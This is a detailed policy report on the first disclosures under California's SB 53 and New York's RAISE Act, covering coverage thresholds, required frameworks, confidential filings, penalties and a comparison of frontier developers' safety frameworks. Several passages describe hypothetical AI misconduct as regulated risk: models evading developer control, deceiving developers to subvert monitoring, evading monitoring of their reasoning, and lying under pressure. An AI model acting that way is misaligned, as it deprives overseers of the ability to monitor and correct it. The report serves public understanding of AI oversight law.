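# The first disclosures under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

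## What the two laws require and which offices receive the documents

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the companies training the most powerful artificial intelligence models to disclose how they test those models and guard against large-scale harm. Both laws concern general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 companies have to publish and report only under California's law.

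Both laws require developers to publish a framework for managing risk and a report with each new model, prepare confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's law also creates a register of developers. Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis written shortly before the bill passed, calls the approach "very light-touch" and lists the concessions to the bill's opponents. For example, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. The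 final law requires what the leading companies already did in part. Anthropic, for example, had voluntarily published a safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's legislature adopted nearly the same finding.

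Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill revising a law that the governor has agreed to sign. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the December article and replaced it with a new one, mostly in SB 53's wording. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendment replaced a computing test with a revenue test in the definition of a large developer, cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start to January 2027. Summaries of the Act from before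 April 2026 often describe provisions that no longer exist.

### Which developers the laws cover

Coverage turns on two numbers, one for computing power and one for revenue, and the numbers are the same in both states.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model can pass the threshold after its first version. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a model on this scale. Companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for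 Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes for New York.

Large frontier developers must produce most of the paperwork. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and all their revenue counts, not just revenue from AI, so a small laboratory inside a big corporation qualifies as large. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million.

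A frontier developer below the revenue line must still publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents, and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clause in each law covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignored these duties would be breaking the law but would not face the civil penalty.

New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and at Empire AI, a research consortium. SB 53 has no express territorial limit and no academic exemption. It does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and it overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since the start of 2025.

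A fixed computing threshold may become outdated, so California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Each year the department must assess whether they still fit the technology and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has a form for public comment on the three terms. The department can only recommend changes, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation.

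### Catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the two laws depends on one defined term. The codified New York definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), follows California's practically word for word. A risk counts as catastrophic if it is both foreseeable and material, and if the harm in question is that a frontier model helps in a material way to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. All the harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of these things:

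- gives expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

This definition is much narrower than "AI risk" in ordinary speech. It excludes a chatbot harming a single user and damage that builds up over thousands of separate small incidents. Its wording on oversight also seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, however costly the attack, because a human was supervising.

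The statute also expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information from a model that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. In its summary, the law firm Wiley Rein adds a condition that evasion of control must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute has no such condition there, and the phrase comes from its definition of a critical safety incident.

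### The public documents

The frontier AI framework is the central public document. Every large frontier developer must write one, publish it conspicuously on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. It has to cover ten subjects:

1. how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to recognise capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
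3. the mitigations it applies on the basis of those assessments;
4. how it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively in-house;
5. its use of outside parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. how it revises the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft and tampering;
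8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure staff carry all this out;
10. how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

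Neither law prescribes what the answers should be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages these risks. Each company picks its own thresholds and mitigations, but failing to comply with its own framework is a violation that carries a penalty. A vague commitment creates much less liability than a precise one, so a cautious lawyer has reason to keep the document general.

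SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten subjects, while the amended RAISE Act requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. New York's drafters may have wanted more detail than California requires. The ten subjects are the same, and Morrison Foerster treats the two mandates as identical. It will be up to New York's regulators, and perhaps its courts, to decide whether the state's wording obliges developers to publish more than they do for California.

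The second public document is the transparency report. All frontier developers must publish one before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and whatever else they did to follow the framework for that model.

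A company can meet this requirement by including the information in a larger publication, such as a system card (the report on testing and safeguards that developers commonly issue with a model). SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, and New York's law omits that language.

Whether a transparency report is due depends on what counts as deploying a model and what counts as substantially modifying one. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes sharing it with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A model that only the company's own staff use therefore requires no transparency report, however capable it is. The law does not define "substantially modified", so the developer's own framework sets the test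 for when an updated model needs a new disclosure.

Companies may redact both kinds of public document to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other state or federal laws. A company that redacts must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither law requires the company to send that version to a state office, so by default nobody outside the company checks the redactions against the original.

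Both laws also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about following their frameworks. These prohibitions don't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### The confidential documents

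Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. This internal-use summary covers models and uses that the transparency report does not. A company may use a powerful model in-house, for instance to write software or conduct research, long before outsiders can use it.

In California a developer can replace the default schedule with another "reasonable schedule" by specifying it in writing to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that receives the summaries. In New York a developer may request a different schedule, but the state office must agree to it. Both laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a filing is only as informative as the assessments it summarizes. The obligation to have a process for making those assessments comes from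 the framework.

The other confidential filing is the incident report. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models. The statutes list four kinds, in this order:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised;
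3. the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, and thereby demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model's deception of its developer is the only type of incident that is reportable without actual harm, and it must meet further conditions. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable in itself if nobody is hurt. California legislators deliberately narrowed the requirement through late amendments to SB 53, which restricted certain categories of incident to events that cause actual harm.

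The report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend the report as they learn more. Members of the public can also report incidents in either state. The state office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

The two laws differ most in their deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, according to the codified section on Counsel Stack. New York allows 72 hours, and that period can start earlier because it begins when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Under New York's law, a company therefore can't wait for a firm conclusion from its investigation before reporting.

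Both states require disclosure within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, which does not have to be the office that handles ordinary incident reports. Wiley Rein reads the New York text as still requiring the 72-hour report afterwards.

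Each state's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will meet the state's incident-reporting requirements by complying with the designated federal document. New York requires such a developer to send the state copies of its federal incident reports when it files them. California does not, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from developers that choose this option.

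Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. The California legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use material to staff with a specific need to know. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers to internal-use assessments under section 1421, while the amended Act places the duty to send them in section 1422. The Act elsewhere provides for confidential submission of the summaries, so the legislature almost certainly meant to exempt them.

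SB 53 also creates a channel for employee reports, which the RAISE Act does not. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report on their employer to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports through it monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed. Reports to the Attorney General under these provisions are exempt from public-records law.

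### Registration in New York

A large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state and has paid its share of the costs, a requirement with no counterpart in California. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, the developer must provide its identity and trading names, its principal address and New York offices, and three contact persons who can answer official inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more or held one in the preceding five years, while a publicly traded company need only list holders of 50 percent or more.

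The statement lasts two years, or until the model changes owner or the filed information materially changes. Developers jointly pay the cost of administering the Act through assessments. A developer that fails to file or to correct false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. The state office can impose this penalty itself after notice and a hearing, and can also recover any unpaid assessment.

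The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is unclear from the Act how much else will be public. Its public-records exemption covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but not disclosure statements, so access to the ownership lists depends on the ordinary rules for state records.

### Where each document goes

New York's statute refers only to an "office" within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has taken on that role and opened registration, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November. California receives filings through a secure portal linked from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial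 Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page on the Cal OES website. The portal is open to the public as well as developers, and accepts reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments.

| Recipient | What arrives there | Who provides it, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own website (both states) | Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers; yearly review, and 30 days to publish a material change | The document, less redactions |
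| Developer's own website (both states) | Transparency report | All frontier developers, by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model; large ones add risk summaries | The document, less redactions |
| Cal OES | Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers, within 15 days of discovery; members of the public may also report | Not the reports; Cal OES sends aggregated information to the legislature and governor |
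| Cal OES | Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers, every three months or on their own reasonable schedule | Nothing |
| California Attorney General | Whistleblower reports; possibly incident reports passed on by Cal OES | Covered employees, at any time | Not the reports; the Attorney General sends aggregated information to the legislature and governor |
| DIGIT | Critical safety incident reports | All frontier developers, within 72 hours; members of the public may also report | Not the reports; DIGIT sends aggregated information to the governor and legislative leaders |
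| DIGIT | Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers, every three months or on a schedule DIGIT accepts | No access to the summaries |
| DIGIT | Disclosure statements | Large frontier developers, before operating in the state and at least every two years | A list of those that have filed |
| New York Attorney General | Incident reports and internal-use summaries that DIGIT passes on | DIGIT, at its discretion | Nothing |

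The two Attorneys General enforce the laws, but developers send their regular filings to other offices. New York's Act lets DIGIT share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. SB 53 allows incident reports and whistleblower reports to be shared with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It has no matching provision for internal-use summaries, so Cal OES has no express way to pass them on, even though California's Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to send a compliant one.

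### Penalties and dates

In both states, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on severity. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case in California, and New York's Act expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations. Employees in California can sue over retaliation, and a judge may award attorney's fees to those who win. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company near the $500 million revenue line, and far less for the largest developers. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but they are small enough that much of the pressure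 to comply probably has to come from publicity and the prospect of litigation.

California's publication and reporting duties for developers have all applied since 1 January 2026. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Cal OES does not have to report on the internal-use summaries, even in aggregate.

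New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes full effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large frontier developers to register. DIGIT's annual reports begin in January 2028. They can cover more than California's incident report, including recommended changes to the Act and any information DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT can also write rules in the meantime. The Act specifically lets it consider requiring developers to provide information after an incident or to send the state their frameworks, which for now they only have to post online.

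## The first published frameworks

SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (codified text, Counsel Stack). The law doesn't require a particular title or format, so a developer can write a new document or rely on an existing safety policy. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document. xAI renamed its existing policy and revised it slightly, while Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon continue to use policies that predate the law.

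All seven companies had already published a safety policy by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists them among twelve companies that had done so. Most of the dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of unannounced changes that includes an inventory of public versions compiled up to about September 2026.

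| Company | In place on 1 January 2026 | New versions in 2026 | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | 2 March, 8 June, 24 July | New document for the law, with the voluntary policy kept alongside |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May | New document for the law, with the voluntary policy kept alongside |
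| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | 30 June | Existing policy renamed with references to the law, later rewritten |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 17 April | Existing policy, revised |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, 7 April; version 2.1, October | Existing policy, expanded and renamed |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | February | Existing policy, revised |
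| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | None in Zhu's inventory | Existing policy, unchanged |

Anthropic was the first major company to publish, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI (2025) followed with a framework dated two days before SB 53 took effect. The opening section says the framework complies with the law, and a footnote reproduces the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the text comes from xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Zhu traced 43 commitments from that policy and found that only four had changed in substance and that xAI had added five new ones.

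OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework almost five months after the law took effect. Zhu's inventory lists no other OpenAI framework after April 2025, so the voluntary Preparedness Framework was apparently the only document that could have met the requirement in the meantime. A dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex concerned one of the Preparedness Framework's safeguard clauses.

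Google's policy is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which the lab published a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has not introduced a separate compliance document. Meta renamed its policy twice in 2026. Version 2 was the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and the AI safety paper *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites version 2.1 as the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

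### Which of them the law covers

California requires a framework only from companies that pass both the computing and revenue thresholds. Developers seldom disclose how much computing a model took, so outsiders have to estimate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The Brookings Institution says the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also says that no current model meets the threshold. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company that has neither trained nor started training a frontier model has no duties under SB 53.

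Judging by their own documents, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all think that SB 53 applies to them. xAI declared its compliance, OpenAI names the subsidiary responsible for complying, and Anthropic describes itself as one of the frontier developers that ought to be transparent about the risks.

The position of the other four is less certain. California keeps no public register of large frontier developers, and it is unclear whether each of these companies treats its policy as its SB 53 framework. Microsoft and Amazon are the hardest to classify because both sell access to other companies' models, and selling access does not by itself bring a company under the law. If either has not itself trained a model above the threshold, its policy remains voluntary, and the state cannot fine the company for departing from it.

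### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic describes the Frontier Compliance Framework as its compliance document for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". In February 2026 Anthropic named the RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the requirements it addresses through the framework and other public documents. The European code is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has its own term for large-scale harm, "systemic risk", and its signatories commit to defining measurable tiers for each such risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's later one both use the term and the tiers.

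The framework first covered risks from cyber offence, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and from sabotage and loss of control. These correspond roughly to the three branches of California's definition of catastrophic risk. The sabotage category concerns an AI model working against its developer or user. Anthropic now also lists harmful manipulation, a category from the European code that has no counterpart in SB 53.

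Each category has tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic evaluates its frontier models against them. For example, the second tier for sabotage and loss of control, "Automated R&D", covers models doing AI research themselves. Another tier covers the production of novel chemical or biological weapons.

The framework also describes the company's approach to mitigating risks, protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. Anthropic states that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. It lists penetration testing (simulated attacks on its systems), programmes for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, third-party risk assessments, and incident response rehearsals.

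This passage is vaguer than what Anthropic had promised voluntarily. In the Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026, Anthropic committed to develop plans for auditing its security programme. It expected the audits to include independent validation of the threat modelling, sampling of whether controls worked in practice, and broad testing by renowned outside experts. Zhu found that when Anthropic removed that commitment from the voluntary policy, the closest remaining text was the security section of the compliance framework. Anthropic now has a legal duty to follow its statements about independent security review, but those statements no longer specify who does the reviewing or what they examine.

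#### Why Anthropic kept a separate voluntary policy

Anthropic had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and could have designated it as the statutory framework. Instead, it kept the policy as a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements. OpenAI says it kept its own Preparedness Framework because a voluntary policy can differ from the law, for example by covering models below the legal computing threshold or defining severe risk differently.

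Keeping the two documents separate also limits Anthropic's legal exposure, although the company does not give this as a reason. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the duty to follow a published framework creates further risk for developers. Anthropic can be penalized for departing from its Frontier Compliance Framework, but probably not for departing from its Responsible Scaling Policy, unless it makes a false or misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk in the process.

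Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices. The law requires companies to keep publishing a framework, but they can still change what their voluntary policies promise. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and it published a long explanation of the decision.

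#### Four versions in seven months

The framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, describes three revisions:

| Version | Date | Changes Anthropic lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised tiers in all four risk categories to match its evolving threat models and capability assessments; first tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the Automated R&D threshold and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; minor changes in terminology |
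| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the Automated R&D threshold again to match the Responsible Scaling Policy; minor corrections in terminology |

In practice, Anthropic has been revising its voluntary policy first and then the compliance framework that SB 53 requires. It published version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February and revised the framework six days later. The current version, 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on 8 July, and a revised framework followed on 24 July. SB 53 permits this as long as Anthropic publishes and justifies each material change within 30 days. Anthropic repeats that deadline in the framework and also promises to keep a changelog, which the statute does not require.

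The changelog is now the only official record of the earlier versions. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn all three earlier texts from the portal where it hosts the framework. Anyone without a saved copy can read that Anthropic revised the Automated R&D threshold in June to "better reflect the underlying threat model", but cannot check whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach. The withdrawn texts were in force for nearly seven months after the law took effect. A researcher checking whether Anthropic followed its framework when it released a model in April would need the March version. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it in an investigation, but SB 53 does not require a company to keep superseded frameworks online.

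### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a 20-page document with a similar layout to Anthropic's, with risk tiers in section 2.4, security in section 3 and the update process in section 7.1 of both. OpenAI uses the document as its whole statutory framework in California, but as a public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in the EU.

The four risk categories are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI sets three tiers for each category except harmful manipulation. It considers its approach to that category exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

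The CBRN tiers are the most concrete. A tier 1 model offers little beyond public information or gives minor help to experts. A tier 2 model gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is someone with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat through connected equipment without a human.

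OpenAI took the upper two tiers almost word for word from the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. That policy requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a High model, and it requires them even during development for a Critical model. The Frontier Governance Framework does not tie any particular safeguard to a tier. In it, OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy a model if the risk remaining after mitigations exceeds "acceptable" levels. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking that promise, but a breach of the Preparedness Framework's more specific rule would be easier to prove.

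In cyber offence, a tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model with suitable tools can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in many hardened critical systems, or devise and execute new attack strategies from only a high-level goal. For loss of control, a tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and no monitoring can reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI warns that the tiers may change substantially, except those for AI self-improvement.

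To classify a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests as proxies for dangerous capabilities, with cutoff scores set in advance. Some tests can show that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour, and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It treats the capability found in a single round of testing as a lower bound, and has classified models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. After weighing the safeguards, it documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group.

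OpenAI explains how it uses evidence in the decision but never quantifies acceptable risk. Its paraphrase of California's damage threshold also mentions more than 50 deaths but omits serious injuries, although the document adopts the full statutory definition elsewhere. The tiers have no separate criteria for nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and that access to fissile material is a strong barrier, so it concentrates on biological and chemical threats.

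The framework is also unclear about when a modified model needs a new transparency report, a question SB 53 leaves to each developer. OpenAI has rules for updating its model reports, including a check every six months and an update when further training materially changes a model's capabilities. But it introduces these rules for models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI may well apply the same test in California, since it sells largely the same models in both places, but it does not commit to doing so.

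### xAI's two frameworks

xAI's December 2025 framework contained the only numerical risk limits in the three frameworks written or adapted for SB 53 whose thresholds are publicly documented in detail. The company had built a set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. It also set a limit on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model could be deployed if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2.

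The first limit is strict, but the second is so loose that a model that lied in 49 percent of the tests would have met it. A low score on MASK is also weak evidence about loss of control, since the test measures honesty under pressure in short exchanges, not whether a model can escape oversight. Still, an outsider with access to the tests could have checked both figures.

The December document also listed the stages of biological and chemical weapons development where xAI's filters would block detailed help, including planning, evading supply-chain controls, acquiring listed pathogens and chemicals, and particular laboratory methods. xAI said it identified these stages with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards institute NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The document set no threshold for cyberattacks. Outside assessments had found xAI's models less capable than a human professional,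 so the company relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests.

xAI (2026) replaced this text on 30 June with one that follows the European code and does not name the California law. Both numerical limits disappeared, along with the detailed list of blocked stages and the names of the outside organisations. xAI now promises to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of safety, without saying what the criteria are. It also states that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document contains no tiers. Several sentences in that passage match OpenAI's framework of a month earlier word for word, including the one about tiers, which suggests that xAI borrowed from OpenAI or that both worked from a common source.

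Some of the new commitments are stronger. xAI now promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It has extended its security planning beyond motivated non-state attackers to insiders and state-sponsored groups, and it covers harmful manipulation for the first time. Although it did not add a cyber threshold, it takes cyber risk much more seriously, stating that frontier models working as agents can already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance and exploit development.

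Zhu counted 44 substantive changes between the two versions. xAI weakened or removed 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10. Zhu found no published explanation of the revision. Unless Zhu missed one, xAI appears not to have met SB 53's requirement to justify material changes.

### The policies of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The four older policies all use capability thresholds, but they define them in different ways. These are examples from the versions that METR and Zhu quote:

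| Company and version | A concrete threshold or commitment |
|---|---|
| Google, September 2025 | The first CBRN threshold is a model that helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, April 2026 | A model above the high-risk threshold may be deployed externally only with strong additional evidence that mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
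| Microsoft, February 2025 | CBRN risk is high if a model meaningfully helps a PhD-level expert develop a novel threat, or someone with a science or engineering education develop a known one |
| Amazon, February 2025 | When a model crosses a critical capability threshold, the development team applies "appropriate safeguards" |

Microsoft's threshold is the most specific of these about who receives the help and what they could do with it. Google's depends on the word "severe". Google had earlier removed a number from another threshold, which concerns how far AI would have to speed up AI development. Its February 2025 policy gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while the version in force when SB 53 began refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". That version also lets Google consider how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models when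 deciding whether to deploy it. The current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), raises security expectations against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It also explains more clearly when Google reassesses new versions of a model, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Meta's April revision changed the consequence of reaching its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", a change Meta announced in its changelog. The older policy also required staff to reduce the risk to moderate levels, so the two policies differ less than their labels do. The revision also expanded the framework, adding 57 commitments by Zhu's count, which does not separate out those Meta added because of SB 53.

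The Meta policy in force from January to April 2026 may not have covered every model that SB 53 requires. The law requires a large developer's framework to apply to all its frontier models, but Meta's policy covered only models that exceed the capabilities of existing frontier models. It had also covered models that match those capabilities until March 2025, when Meta edited the text without changing the version number. If Meta had a model above the law's computing threshold that only matched its rivals, the policy would not have covered it.

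Microsoft's February 2026 revision of its framework shows how a legal minimum can lower a voluntary standard. The company had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in the changelog that it did so "to align with regulatory obligations". It did not name the regulation, but SB 53 and the European code both require a yearly review.

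### The frameworks against the ten statutory subjects

The table compares OpenAI's framework and both of xAI's with the ten subjects that SB 53 requires frameworks to cover. For the other four companies, it relies mainly on METR's comparison of the policies in place in December 2025. That comparison does not cover standards, incident response or internal use, and it treats internal and external oversight as one subject.

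| Subject | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Names ISO and NIST standards | Names ISO and NIST standards and industry practices | Names ISO and NIST standards and the European code | Not compared |
| Thresholds | Three tiers in three of four categories | Two numerical limits | Mentions tiers but defines none | All four set thresholds |
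| Mitigations | General approach, not tied to tiers | Refusal training, instructions, filters on listed topics | Refusal training, instructions, CBRN filters | All four include them |
| Deployment decisions | No deployment if remaining risk is unacceptable | Review of test results; benefits may outweigh risks | No release or use if risk is unacceptable | All four have conditions for halting deployment |
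| Outside assessment | "May" seek outside input | Names four collaborators | Mentions expert testing, names nobody | All four have oversight provisions |
| Updates | Yearly assessment; published changelog within 30 days | Continuous, with no fixed interval | "Periodically" | All four have an update policy |
| Security of weights | Encryption, approval by several people, logging | Encryption, access by role, monitoring | The same, plus outside audits and a yearly review of security goals | All four include it |
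| Incident response | Written plan; reports within required deadlines | "May" notify law enforcement | Reports when the law requires | Not compared |
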